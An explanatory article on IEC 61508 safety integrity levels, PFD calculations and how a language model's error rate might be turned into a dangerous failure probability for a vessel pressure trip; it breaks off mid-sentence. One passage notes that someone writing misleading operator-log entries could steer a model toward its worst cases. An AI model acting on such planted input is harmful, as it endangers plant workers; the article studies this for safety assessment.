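# Safety integrity levels and the error rates of language models

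## What does a safety integrity level demand?

Functional safety is the branch of safety engineering that deals with systems that detect a dangerous condition in a plant, machine or vehicle and act on it in time. One example is a pressure switch that cuts off a boiler's burner. A thicker boiler wall may protect people nearby just as well, but it falls outside the field because it is passive. The field's central document is IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first issued in 1998 and revised in 2010. Several industries have built their own standards on it, such as IEC 61511 for chemical and oil plants and ISO 26262 for cars. IEC 61508 grades protective functions on a scale of four safety integrity levels, SIL 1 to SIL 4, and each level limits how often a function may fail when people depend on it.

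IEC 61508 grew partly out of a dispute about software. Until the 1980s engineers built protective logic from electromechanical relays, and when programmable controllers reached industry, many of them doubted that such devices belonged in a safety system. Lundteigen (2026) gives their reasons in *Functional Safety*, a chapter for students at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology. Relay circuits were easier to understand and verify. A program could hide a fault for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it, and anyone who modified the program might add a new one. The standard set the requirements that programmable devices had to meet to be used in safety systems. Engineers now raise several of the same objections to neural networks.

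### Hazards and safety functions

A hazard is a potential source of harm, and harm covers injury to people as well as damage to property or the environment. The wording comes from IEC 61508, and *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2024), the Indian edition of the international technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, uses it unchanged. A hazard alone causes no harm. In Lundteigen's example of a washing machine, the hazards are the spinning drum and the water, and the hazardous event is somebody opening the door while the drum turns.

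Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Engineers aim to reduce it to a tolerable level, one that people accept in a given context and with current technology, rather than to zero. IEC 61508 does not set that level, so others must decide it. Offshore oil and gas companies, for example, often accept the loss of a main safety feature, such as the escape ways or the control room, at most once in 10,000 years. They typically limit any single event that could cause such a loss to once in 100,000 years. Lundteigen acknowledges that any such figure has the awkward implication that occasional deaths or injuries are acceptable.

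The equipment under control is the plant, machine or vehicle whose hazards must be controlled. It comes with an ordinary control system, which keeps a tank's level or a motor's speed where the operator wants it. Engineers don't count protective systems as part of this equipment, because they first assess how dangerous it would be without them and only then decide which safety functions to add. A safety function is an action that brings the equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, against one specified hazardous event. For example, a safety function might close a vessel's inlet valve when the pressure passes a set limit. One controller may carry out dozens of safety functions, each against a different event.

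A safety function can fail in two ways. A dangerous failure stops it from acting when it is needed. A safe failure makes it act when it isn't needed, which shuts down the plant, loses production and creates some risk during the restart. Whether a failure is dangerous or safe depends on the task. If a valve won't close, the failure is dangerous when the safety action is to close it and safe when the action is to open it. The safety integrity level concerns only dangerous failures.

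### The four levels

IEC 61508 expresses the limits in two measures, depending on how often the function is needed. PFD is the average probability that the function fails dangerously when it is needed. PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. Lundteigen gives the bands below, and Intertek (2026), a testing and certification company, reproduces the same figures from the standard. The risk reduction factor is 1/PFD, and the last column converts PFH using 8,760 hours per year.

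| Level | PFD (low demand) | Risk reduction factor | PFH (high or continuous demand), per hour | One dangerous failure in roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to < 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ to < 10⁻⁸ | 11,000 to 110,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to < 10⁻³ | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ to < 10⁻⁷ | 1,100 to 11,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to < 10⁻² | 100 to 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ to < 10⁻⁶ | 110 to 1,100 years |
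| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to < 10⁻¹ | 10 to 100 | 10⁻⁶ to < 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 110 years |

A safety function in low demand mode acts at most once a year, and one in high demand mode acts more often. Most emergency shutdowns in process plants are low demand, and a good one may go unused for years. A function in continuous mode has no separate demands because it constantly keeps the equipment in a safe state. *What Is A Mode Of Operation?*, a help page from the automation company Omron, gives machinery speed control, furnace burner control and fly-by-wire flight surfaces as examples.

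Two units are needed because the effect of a hidden failure depends on how often the function is called on. If demands are rare, a technician who tests the function once a year will probably find the defect before the equipment needs protecting, so the relevant measure is the fraction of time the function is out of action. If demands come every week, a demand will expose the defect long before the technician finds it. In continuous mode, the failure leads straight to the hazard unless something else intervenes. The rate of dangerous failures is then roughly the rate of accidents, and a probability per demand would not be a useful measure.

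The two scales also roughly agree at one demand a year, the border between low-demand and high-demand operation. At that rate, a function with a PFD of 10⁻², the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2, lets through 10⁻² hazardous events a year. That is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, almost exactly the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2 in the high-demand column. At fifty demands a year, the same PFD would let through fifty times as many events, and the low-demand column would greatly overstate the function's safety.

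The SIL scale has limits at both ends. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the first part of the standard, does not allow claims of a PFD below 10⁻⁵ or a PFH below 10⁻⁹ for a single safety-related system, because it considers these values the best that relatively complex systems can currently achieve. Simple designs may achieve lower values. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and exclude it, while railway signalling depends on it because it has few other ways to reduce risk. At the other end, a function that fails in more than one demand in ten has no SIL.

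A SIL belongs to a complete safety function. In a plant that normally means three parts in a row: a sensor that measures the pressure, a logic solver (usually a programmable controller) that compares the reading with the limit, and a final element, typically a valve, that acts on the result. If any of the three fails dangerously, so does the function. *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*, a draft third edition of the standard's first part that the British standards body BSI released for comment, notes that the document can be applied to part of a safety function, but that this yields no final SIL for the part. Manufacturers do sell controllers and transmitters with "SIL certificates" from assessors such as TÜV and exida. Such a certificate attests that the product conforms to IEC 61508 and can be used in functions up to a stated level.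 It does not confer that level on the function the buyer builds, which can still fail if, for example, the valve seizes.

### A pressure vessel

Suppose a control system in a chemical plant keeps the pressure in a vessel steady by adjusting an outlet valve. The valve shuts when it should not 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years, and the pressure climbs to a dangerous level. The company will tolerate an overpressure that nothing stops at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 2,000 years. (Both figures are illustrative.) A trip, which is a safety function that closes the inlet when the pressure passes a limit, has to stop enough of these overpressures to stay within the rate the company tolerates.

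If *d* is the number of demands a year and the trip fails in a fraction PFD of them, then *d* × PFD dangerous overpressures a year get past it. Setting that equal to the tolerable rate *h* gives the requirement:

PFD = *h* / *d* = (5 × 10⁻⁴) / 0.1 = 5 × 10⁻³

The risk reduction factor is the inverse, *d* / *h* = 200, so the trip is a SIL 2 function according to the table. It may fail once in 200 calls. The calls come ten years apart, so 200 of them would take 2,000 years, longer than any operator could observe one vessel.

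A trip with a PFD of 9 × 10⁻³ would also fall within SIL 2, but it would let through nearly twice as many overpressures as the company tolerates. Engineers therefore need to know the PFD as well as the level.

The level also depends on what else protects the vessel. Plants commonly fit a mechanical relief valve that opens by itself under excess pressure. If the analysis gives that valve credit (the risk reduction it may count for a component or layer) for a factor of 10, the trip has to supply only the remaining factor of 20. Its PFD could then be 0.05, and SIL 1 would be enough. Lundteigen works through a similar split, in which a trip worth 100 and a relief valve worth 10 give a total factor of 1,000. Multiplying the factors is legitimate only if the two layers fail independently. An ordinary control system may also get credit if it did not cause the problem, but the usual method of analysis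 limits this to a factor of 10, because an analyst cannot claim that the system is more reliable than the weakest function on the SIL scale. The vessel here has no other layer that gets credit, so the trip must supply the whole factor of 200.

Another of Lundteigen's tanks reaches a dangerous pressure once in five years, and the tolerable rate is once in 10,000 years. The rate must therefore fall by a factor of 2,000, and a trip that had to achieve this alone would be a SIL 3 function. This target follows from how often the vessel reaches a dangerous pressure and how often the company will tolerate an accident, so it would be the same whatever hardware or logic the trip used.

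### From a failure rate to a PFD

Since nobody can wait 2,000 years, engineers calculate the PFD from the failure rates of the parts. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, a companion chapter, derives the formula in a few steps. The awkward failures are the dangerous ones that give no sign. A shutdown valve stands open for months, and if it seizes, nothing changes until a technician tries to move it or the pressure rises. Let such failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, and let the operator test the device every τ hours and repair whatever the test reveals. At a time *t* after a test, the probability that the device has already failed is

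1 − e^(−λ*t*) ≈ λ*t*

where the approximation holds as long as λ*t* stays well below 0.1. This probability starts at zero just after a test, climbs in a nearly straight line to λτ just before the next one and then drops back to zero. Its average is half the peak:

PFD ≈ λτ / 2

A sensor with λ = 10⁻⁶ per hour and a yearly test (τ = 8,760 hours) has a PFD of 4.38 × 10⁻³, regardless of the demand rate. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, point out that one can read this number as either the average chance that the function cannot respond if called on or the average share of time it is down. On the second reading, the sensor is down without anyone noticing for about 38 hours in an average year.

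Testing twice as often halves the PFD, to 2.19 × 10⁻³. The sensor fails just as often, but the operator finds out sooner. Failures that the device reports itself matter far less. In one of Lundteigen's examples, a sensor's own diagnostics catch three times as many failures as stay hidden, and a technician repairs the detected ones within eight hours. Counting these raises the PFD only from 4.38 × 10⁻³ to 4.41 × 10⁻³. A real test may also miss some failures. A plant can test its shutdown valves one at a time but can seldom test closing all of them at once, so faults that appear only under the full load stay hidden.

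The PFD of a whole safety function is the sum of the PFDs of its sensor, logic and final element, provided each is small. Lundteigen's example assumes yearly tests and failure rates of 10⁻⁶ per hour for a pressure sensor, 10⁻⁷ for the logic solver and 3 × 10⁻⁶ for a valve. For the vessel, these give the following PFDs, in units of 10⁻³.

| Part of the trip | One device of each kind | Three sensors (two must agree), one logic solver, two valves (either suffices) |
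|---|---|---|
| Sensors | 4.38 | 0.29 |
| Logic solver | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Valves | 13.14 | 1.50 |
| Whole function | 17.96 | 2.23 |
| Requirement | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The plain version's PFD is more than three times the target, and the valve alone would put it over. The redundant version passes. The figures in the last column include common cause failures, in which several redundant devices fail together for the same reason, such as two valves with the same undersized actuator. Lundteigen assumes that 5 per cent of sensor failures and 10 per cent of valve failures are common cause failures. Without them, the total would be 0.75 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 3 range. Including them triples the PFD, mostly because of the valves.

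In the table, the sensors and valves together account for about 1.8 × 10⁻³ of the permitted 5 × 10⁻³, so whatever logic connects them may add at most about 3.2 × 10⁻³, or one missed trip in roughly 310 demands. The conventional controller uses about a seventh of that allowance.

### Random and systematic failures

The formula λτ/2 assumes that failures are random hardware failures, which come from corrosion, fatigue and other wear. Nobody can predict when a particular valve will seize, but the failure rate across thousands of valves is steady enough to measure. A systematic failure comes from a fault in design, specification or procedure. It recurs whenever the conditions that expose the fault recur, and the only way to remove it is to change whatever is at fault. Lundteigen's example is a smoke detector that works perfectly but has been installed in the wrong place. It will miss the fire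 every time, and replacing it with another of the same type will not help.

Systematic failures, the second class, have no λ that an engineer could look up. IEC acknowledges in the introduction to the standard that their probability "cannot in general be quantified", so it lets anyone who has met all the requirements for a given SIL treat the function as having reached its target figure. A SIL therefore sets both a number and a required level of care in how engineers write the specification, how they review and test the design, which tools they use and what they document. These requirements grow stricter from SIL 1 to SIL 4. Because software does not wear out, a SIL for software consists almost entirely of required care, and the standard grades confidence in that care as systematic capability.

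For hardware, a safety integrity level demands a minimum level of redundancy as well as a low enough PFD. That minimum depends on how well engineers understand the device and on what share of its failures are either safe or caught by diagnostics. Lundteigen describes a trip with a SIL 2 requirement and an electronic pressure transmitter for which that share is 85 per cent. One such transmitter supports only SIL 1, so the designer has to add a second even if the calculated PFD is already low enough. She explains that the rule guards against optimism, because a designer who assumes too low a failure rate will calculate too low a PFD.

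There is reason for the distrust. Manufacturers leave systematic faults out of the failure rates they publish, because they cannot foresee how customers will install and maintain a product. Lundteigen writes that many failures in operation have systematic causes, and she expects these to matter more than wear. Plants rarely find and remove every such fault, so some recur in a way that looks random, and analysts commonly count them in the failure rates they compile from field data. This is sensible for valves, because valves of the same kind meet much the same conditions year after year.

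### A language model in the trip

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It writes by repeating that prediction, usually with an element of chance in each choice. General-purpose models such as OpenAI's GPT series, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini are trained further to follow instructions, so the same model can summarise a contract, write a program or interpret instrument readings without having been built for any of these tasks in particular. In the vessel's trip, a language model would replace the controller's comparison of a reading with a limit, and the sensors and valves would stay the same. The model would receive the pressure signals, perhaps with the operators' log and other plant data, and decide whether to close the inlet. Leaving the inlet open during a real overpressure would be a dangerous failure,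 and closing it on a normal day would be a safe one. The computer running the model would still have a failure rate and a test interval. Neither would apply to the model's wrong decisions, since nothing in the model wears out and no yearly test restores it to new, but the allowance of one missed trip in about 310 demands would still cover them. Developers publish error rates for their models, but mostly as the share of test questions a model gets wrong, which is a different quantity from a PFD. An engineer can also check the vessel's controller line by line against a written specification, which consists of a limit and an action. For a trained system, as Lundteigen notes, the specification is only implicit in the training data. Hardly any of a general-purpose model's training data concerns pressure vessels.

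## How do the standards judge software, which does not wear out?

The formula λτ/2 uses the rate λ at which working devices break, and software has no such rate. A program that handles a pressure reading correctly today will handle the same reading correctly in thirty years if nothing around it has changed. Any fault in the program was in every copy on the day of delivery. A yearly test will not find a fault that the same test missed the year before. Adding a second controller that runs the same program doesn't help either, because both copies mishandle the same input at the same moment. IEC 61508 therefore relies on systematic capability for software instead of assigning it a failure rate.

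### Grading the work

Systematic capability, graded from SC 1 to SC 4, is a measure of confidence that an element, such as a controller or a library of program functions, is free enough of systematic faults for a safety function of the matching SIL. The grade applies only to a stated function of the element, and only if the buyer follows the manufacturer's safety manual. Each element of the vessel's trip usually needs SC 2, and the trip must also meet its PFD target.

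To reach a grade, developers work through tables of techniques. IEC (2010) placed the main software tables in a normative annex of the standard's third part and added more detailed ones for information. Each row names a technique and grades it for each SIL. Lundteigen explains the grades. "Highly recommended" (HR) means that a developer who leaves the technique out must explain why. "Recommended" (R) leaves the developer free to choose a comparable measure without explanation. A dash means no advice either way. "Not recommended" (NR) is strong advice against, and a developer who uses the technique anyway must justify it. The standard's second part, which covers hardware and whole systems, also has mandatory measures (M). These are some of her examples:

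| Technique or measure | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation of each development step (Part 2) | M | M | M | M |
| Programming language with strict checks on data types (Part 3) | HR | HR | HR | HR |
| Systematic checks on error-prone parts of the language (Part 3) | – | – | HR | HR |
| Mathematical specification of the design (Part 2) | – | R | R | R |

A higher SIL also requires developers to apply the same technique more rigorously. The 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010 (Edition 2)* (2023), a guide for assessors from a British industry group, reproduces the standard's informal scale of rigour. R1 covers methods with few or no objective acceptance criteria, such as field trials. R2 requires objective criteria, such as a measure of how much of the program the tests have run. R3 requires systematic reasoning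 that a property holds, such as a formal proof. The standard suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4.

The standard also calls for more independent assessors at higher SILs. One independent person may assess software for SIL 1, but for SIL 3 the standard recommends against this and calls for at least a separate department. For SIL 4 it calls for a separate organisation. The guide covers SIL 1 to 3 and gives only limited guidance on SIL 4.

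### What the techniques take for granted

The tables assume that developers begin with a written specification. Lundteigen's examples of its contents include the statement "the software shall trip the reactor on high pressure", a time limit of 500 milliseconds for the trip, and a predefined safe state for when the pressure signal is invalid. Developers then divide the software into modules, write the code and test each stage against the document that preceded it.

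They must also be able to trace every requirement to the part of the program that fulfils it, and every part of the program back to a requirement. Lundteigen traces the high-pressure requirement to a particular transmitter, the input card and channel where its signal arrives, and the output channel that drives the valve. If a channel has no requirement, or a requirement has no channel, an assessor can see that something is wrong.

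People must also be able to read the design. The automation company ABB, whose safety controller Lundteigen uses as an example, forbids loops and parallel execution in safety programs that customers write for it in a text-based language. Its programming tool will not load a program that breaks certain rules. These restrictions rule out a lot of clever code, but they keep programs simple enough to check line by line.

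Finally, testers need to know how much of the program their tests have exercised. The comparison in the vessel's controller has one branch for readings below the limit and another for readings above it, so a test just below the limit and a test just above it run both branches. Because the code treats all readings on one side of the limit alike, these two tests also show what it will do with thousands of untested readings.

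*Can AI Code Be Safe?*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, lists sixteen properties that software should have if its developers meet the standard's requirements. They include completeness, correctness, simplicity, predictability and repeatability. Over 200 requirements contribute to these properties, which should emerge from the work as a whole. Analog Devices calls this the goal of the standard, but it isn't guaranteed, since a careful team can meet every requirement and still leave a fault in the program.

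### Three routes for software that already exists

Engineers usually reuse some existing software, so Part 3 of the standard offers three routes by which such software can qualify. Route 1S is for software whose developers followed the standard from the start. Route 2S, called "proven in use", relies on a record of past operation. Route 3S is for software developed in some other way, and engineers assemble the specification, design documents and test evidence to show that it has the required properties.

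The 2010 text defined Route 2S by referring to requirements in Part 2, which excludes software. IEC fixed this in 2016 with a separate technical specification, which allows proven-in-use claims only for SIL 1 and SIL 2. The software's description must meet the same rules as a specification for new software and also cover its previous use. That previous use must match the new application in a specified combination of conditions. IEC warns that even an exact match doesn't make the software deterministic, because hidden internal states can affect how it runs. For instance, many short runs would not reveal a counter that overflows after a year of uninterrupted running. IEC also expects difficulty with software that takes in analogue data or a clock signal, because those values rarely repeat exactly.

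Lundteigen reports a rule of thumb from the certification company exida that a hardware operating record should cover 30 million hours across at least ten different applications. A thousand devices would need 3.4 years to accumulate those hours. She adds that an upgrade can make the record worthless. This problem is worse for software that its maker updates every few months.

### The 2010 entry on artificial intelligence

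The software tables of the standard's 2010 edition have one row for artificial intelligence, called "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". Analog Devices' *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier post on the company's blog, reports that the row has a dash at SIL 1 and "not recommended" from SIL 2 to SIL 4. The post interprets these grades as applying to AI in general. Lundteigen goes further and writes that the 2010 edition does not permit AI at all.

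The row covers less than either reading suggests. It is listed among techniques that let a running system tolerate faults, such as retrying a failed operation or continuing with reduced functions, and it covers only AI that helps with this. No row in the tables grades a neural network that decides whether to close the vessel's inlet. A developer may also use a technique marked "not recommended" if they can justify it. Part 7 of the standard, which explains the techniques, even describes AI fairly favorably. Analog Devices quotes its statement that AI can support supervisory actions very efficiently "in diverse channels of a system".

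The rest of the standard gives Lundteigen's conclusion a better basis. Any component that decides whether to close the inlet is part of the safety function, so all the ordinary software requirements apply to it, and she names several properties that a trained system can hardly be shown to have. The grade may also change, since the Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC TR 5469 marks the row as under review for the next edition of IEC 61508.

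### Can software have a failure probability?

The IEC avoids assigning a failure rate to software, and *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023), written for the security company Trail of Bits, defends that position for AI as well. Khlaaf argues that software failures are systematic, as when two parts of a program wrongly access the same variable at the same time. She considers it technically infeasible to measure the safety of software as though its failures were random, and thinks even a successful measurement would do little to uncover the design faults behind them.

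Researchers in software reliability have long replied that the program may be deterministic but the demands on it are not. Nobody knows in advance under what circumstances the next overpressure will occur. Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability that a demand takes the form *x*, and let *F* be the set of demands that the program mishandles. The probability that it fails on the next demand is then

PFD = Σ *Q*(*x*), summed over all *x* in *F*

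The distribution *Q* is the system's operational profile. For a fixed program and profile, this PFD is as real as a valve's.

Suppose the vessel's controller ignores pressure readings for a few seconds whenever the plant switches to backup power, so it always misses an overpressure that occurs in those seconds. If one overpressure in 500 coincides with a switch, the fault contributes 2 × 10⁻³ to the PFD, which fits within the 3.2 × 10⁻³ left for the logic. In a plant with an unreliable power supply, where one overpressure in 50 coincides with a switch, the same program contributes 2 × 10⁻² and misses the target. The contribution depends on the plant as well as the program, so a manufacturer could not state it on the controller's data sheet.

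The example also shows why many engineers distrust the calculation. Anyone who knew about the fault would correct the program rather than enter it in the sum as one failure in 500. Before finding it, they could not list *F*. They would probably be wrong about *Q* too, because a power dip may disturb the outlet valve and cause the overpressure. That would make the coincidence far more common than chance alone. These rare combinations matter most for safety, and plants have the least data on them.

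The best argument for measuring the software's failure rate is that the vessel's owner needs a number. The tolerable rate of overpressures is a frequency, and software that fails one time in fifty will exceed it however carefully its developers worked. The IEC also uses a target figure, but infers it from the developer's care, and that inference is harder to check than a measurement.

The standard's software tables include probabilistic testing, which makes sense only if software has a failure probability. The Bureau of Indian Standards text considers this technique applicable to AI. A tester has to define a target probability and a test set that can measure the actual one. The objections about unknown faults and unknown profiles show that the actual probability is hard to learn, but not that it is meaningless. With a conventional controller, engineers can mostly leave the dispute unresolved,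 because they can rely on a specification, a readable program and test coverage.

### A language model against the requirements

A language model consists of ordinary program code and a very large set of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The code mostly multiplies and adds, and engineers can specify, review and test it like any other code. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, existing standards can cover libraries of such code. The difficulties lie with the parameters, which give the model its behaviour.

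The vessel's trip has a one-sentence specification. A programmer would turn that sentence into code, but if an engineer gives it to a model as an instruction, it becomes part of the model's input. Its effect then depends on parameters that training fixed before anyone thought of this vessel. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, when the specification is only implicit in the training data, there are no individual statements to trace the behaviour to.

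When a task is this simple, a tester can tell whether each answer is right, but a few lines of conventional code could do the task instead. Developers would want a model for a task such as interpreting the operators' log, and nobody can specify that task completely. The Bureau of Indian Standards text gives a similar example of a system that must detect every pedestrian. The developers would have to define all the forms a pedestrian can take, including a person in a wheelchair.

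Khlaaf argues that general-purpose models are hard to assess mainly because they have no defined operating envelope, which leaves too many possible uses to evaluate. She proposes that developers state the conditions under which a system is designed to work, as makers of automated vehicles do. For a model in a pressure trip, this would partly solve the problem, but it would specify the model's surroundings more than its behaviour.

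Traceability fails more completely, because no identifiable group of parameters corresponds to the requirement that an invalid signal must lead to a safe state. A developer can train the model further on examples of invalid signals, but according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, data added to reduce one risk also affects the measures against others. The extra training might make the model better at recognising a broken transmitter but also more likely to mistake a genuine overpressure for a transmitter fault. In a conventional program, engineers usually design such measures so that they don't interfere with each other, and can test each one separately.

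Reviewers can't read a trained system's parameters as they would read code. Lundteigen lists freedom from design faults, simplicity and predictability among the properties that AI makes hard to demonstrate, partly because nobody can inspect a trained system in the usual way. Formal proof, the highest level of rigour, is possible for small parts of an AI system but, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, hardly possible for the whole.

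A model can score well on test coverage without having been tested thoroughly. Neural networks typically contain no branching statements, so a handful of inputs may run nearly every line of code, which makes even 100 per cent coverage almost worthless as evidence. A few tests near the limit also don't show that the model handles the readings in between correctly, whereas they do for the controller. The model might treat 9.8 bar and 9.9 bar correctly but get 9.85 wrong because the log mentions a faulty gauge.

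A language model can meet the requirement for a defined configuration. If the operator keeps its own copy of the parameters and stops all further training, engineers know which version is running and can assess any replacement before they install it. An operator who reaches the model through its developer's online service depends on the developer to make this possible. A fixed model may still give different answers to the same input.

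These gaps rule out Route 1S and leave little evidence for Route 3S. Route 2S, proven in use, first requires a description that meets the rules for a specification, and the model lacks one. People use general-purpose models on an enormous scale, but mostly for conversation and office work, without a reliable record of which answers were wrong, and developers replace the models often. An operator could start a relevant record by running a fixed model beside the real trip and logging what the model would have done, but with one overpressure in ten years, the vessel would add very little to that record.

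## How can a model's error rate be turned into a dangerous failure probability?

An accuracy score is the share of test questions that a model gets right, whereas a PFD is the share of real emergencies in which a safety function fails to act. Subtracting the accuracy from 1 therefore does not give a PFD that can be looked up in the SIL table. For a model that is 99 per cent accurate, the subtraction would give 10⁻², which, if read as a PFD, is exactly on the line between SIL 1 and SIL 2. To get a PFD from test results, an engineer has to specify the safety function, define what counts as one demand on it, separate dangerous errors from safe ones, weight the demands by how often the plant meets them, and name the test oracle, which is the procedure that decides whether the model failed.

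### Which errors count

The trip's function is to close the vessel's inlet before the pressure becomes dangerous, and the model answers either "close" or "leave open". This narrow task helps the engineer because failure is easy to define. An inlet that stays open during an overpressure is clearly a failure, whereas nobody can say in general what counts as a failure of a general-purpose model.

The engineer must also decide what counts as one demand. Zhao (2026), in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*, points out that a single question and answer may be one demand for a narrow task, while settling a customer's billing dispute may take several exchanges. Assessors must therefore specify where a task begins and ends and what the model carries over from the previous one. For the vessel, one demand is one overpressure, lasting from when the pressure passes the limit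 until the inlet closes or the pressure becomes dangerous. If the plant queries the model every second, the inlet may still close in time after a wrong first answer and a right second one, in which case the demand counts as a success.

Only failures that leave the inlet open too long are dangerous, including a correct answer that arrives after the time limit. Whether an answer that is neither "close" nor "leave open", such as a request for more information, is dangerous depends on the ordinary code around the model. It is a safe failure if the code closes the inlet unless it receives a clear "leave open", and a dangerous failure if the code waits for a clear "close". The same model answers can therefore result in different PFDs.

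Evasive answers are common enough to affect the PFD. Zhao cites a study that sorted responses from three model families into correct, avoidant and incorrect. Versions trained to follow instructions were correct more often, but they avoided fewer questions and gave plausible wrong answers more often. In a trip that closes on any unclear answer, such training could raise both the accuracy score and the PFD.

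### The formula

The probability of a dangerous failure on the next demand is

PFD = Σ *P*(*x*) × *q*(*x*), summed over all forms *x* that a demand can take

This is the formula for conventional software with one more factor, *q*(*x*), which is the chance that the model fails dangerously when *x* occurs. *P*(*x*), written *Q*(*x*) in the conventional formula, is the operational profile, which gives the probability that the next demand takes the form *x*.

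For a deterministic program and a fully specified demand, *q*(*x*) is either 0 or 1, and the sum reduces to the earlier one. Zhao gives the formula in that form to illustrate testing under realistic use, and notes that IEC does not prescribe the calculation. But a language model can answer the same input differently on different runs. If it would leave the inlet open in 3 of 1,000 runs on the same overpressure, *q*(*x*) is 0.003.

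A deterministic model can also have a fractional *q*(*x*). Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, use the same sum for the systems that shut down nuclear reactors. Their *x* is a class of plant incidents, and the software may handle most incidents in a class correctly and a few wrongly.

Language makes this variation within a class hard to control. A calculator that ignores spaces gives the same answer for "17+25" and "17 + 25", but a language model may respond differently to two wordings of the same request. Zhao cites an experiment in which changing the prompt format without changing its meaning moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. So *q*(*x*) has to average over the wordings that operators use. Suppose the day shift writes 70 per cent of the log entries in full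 sentences, on which the model fails dangerously with probability 0.001, and the night shift writes the rest in abbreviations, on which it fails dangerously with probability 0.015. Then *q*(*x*) = 0.7 × 0.001 + 0.3 × 0.015 = 0.0052. An engineer who tested only full sentences would report 0.001, about a fifth of the correct value.

An earlier method avoided some of this difficulty by working with images. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divided the possible inputs into small cells, estimated a classifier's reliability in each, and added up the results, weighted by the operational profile. Text is harder to divide this way, because two sentences that a computer represents similarly can mean opposite things.

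Each *q*(*x*) also applies to only one configuration of the model. Zhao lists what has to stay fixed, including the parameters, the standing instructions, the settings that control randomness, any documents the system retrieves and any filters on its output. Changing any of these may change every *q*(*x*) in the sum.

### How often each demand arises

Testers can estimate the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) directly if their test cases occur in the same proportions as real demands. The estimate is the proportion of tests that result in a dangerous failure. Littlewood and Strigini (1997) describe this method, called statistical testing, in *Guidelines for Statistical Testing*, written for the European Space Agency. A random process generates the test cases with the probabilities they would have in actual use.

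The most developed version of this idea for language models is HIP-LLM, from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025). It defines a model's reliability as the probability that the model completes a stated number of future tasks without failure under a given operational profile. If the tasks are independent and each succeeds with probability θ, the probability that all *n* succeed is θⁿ. The failure probability for a single task is 1 − θ.

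HIP-LLM divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. It estimates a success rate for each subdomain, partly from results in related ones, and weights these rates by how often users bring each kind of task. The assessor supplies a range of prior beliefs about the model, whereas most statistical methods of this type use only one, so the output is a range of plausible reliabilities. This range is wide when there is little data and the assessor is unsure.

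The weights given to different tasks can affect the failure rate more than the choice of model. Two of the reading tests were BoolQ, which asks yes-or-no questions about short passages, and RACE-H, which uses multiple-choice questions from high-school exams. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 per cent on BoolQ and 55.2 per cent on RACE-H, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 90.0 and 84.0 per cent. Weighting these scores by two different task mixes gives the following failure rates.

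| Model | 90% BoolQ, 10% RACE-H | 10% BoolQ, 90% RACE-H |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 41.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10.6% | 15.4% |

The two models look nearly equal on the first mix alone. The paper's estimated reliability curves sometimes disagree with its table of scores (Claude Haiku 3.5 has the highest score on RACE-H but the lowest curve), so the raw scores are the safer basis for this comparison. The weights are also illustrative. The team had no records of real use, so in its main experiments it set the weights from the sizes of the datasets.

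For the vessel, the subdomains would be kinds of overpressure. Their weights would have to come from hazard analysis and the records of similar plants, because the vessel's own records would contain almost no overpressures. An operational profile also assumes that nobody chooses the demands. Someone who could write misleading entries in the operators' log would pick the cases with the highest *q*(*x*), and the average would then understate the risk.

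### Who decides that the model failed

The formula assumes that testers notice every dangerous failure in a test. This is easy for a conventional trip. Bishop and Povyakalo explain that every simulated incident in a nuclear protection test should shut down the reactor, so the tester knows the right response in advance. An engineer who simulates overpressures in the vessel also knows the right response, because the simulation contains the true pressure.

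The advantage disappears if the test cases come from old logs and nobody recorded the actual pressure. Experts then have to judge whether the model should have closed the inlet, and they may disagree. Developers often use a second language model as the judge, and Zhao warns that such judges tend to favour longer answers, answers in a particular position, and their own output.

Even a small rate of judging errors can greatly distort the estimate of a small failure probability. Suppose the true PFD is 0.005, and the judge misses one dangerous failure in five and wrongly marks 1 per cent of the good responses as failures. The measured rate is 0.8 × 0.005 + 0.01 × 0.995 ≈ 0.014, nearly three times the true one, and most of the recorded failures would be the judge's mistakes. If the judge never marked a good response as a failure but still missed one failure in five, the measured rate would be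 too low, at 0.004.

The measured error rate also depends on the scoring rule. In the HIP-LLM experiments, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 47.1 per cent on 257 programming tasks when only its first attempt counted, and 49.4 per cent when one success in three attempts was enough. A trip usually has to rely on its first attempt, so the first-attempt score is usually the relevant one.

### One answer per demand

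Suppose a pressure switch calls the model once for each overpressure. The model errs on 1 per cent of these demands. In half of the errors it leaves the inlet open, and in the other half it closes the inlet but records the wrong cause, which endangers nobody. (All these figures are stipulated.) The model's dangerous failure probability is

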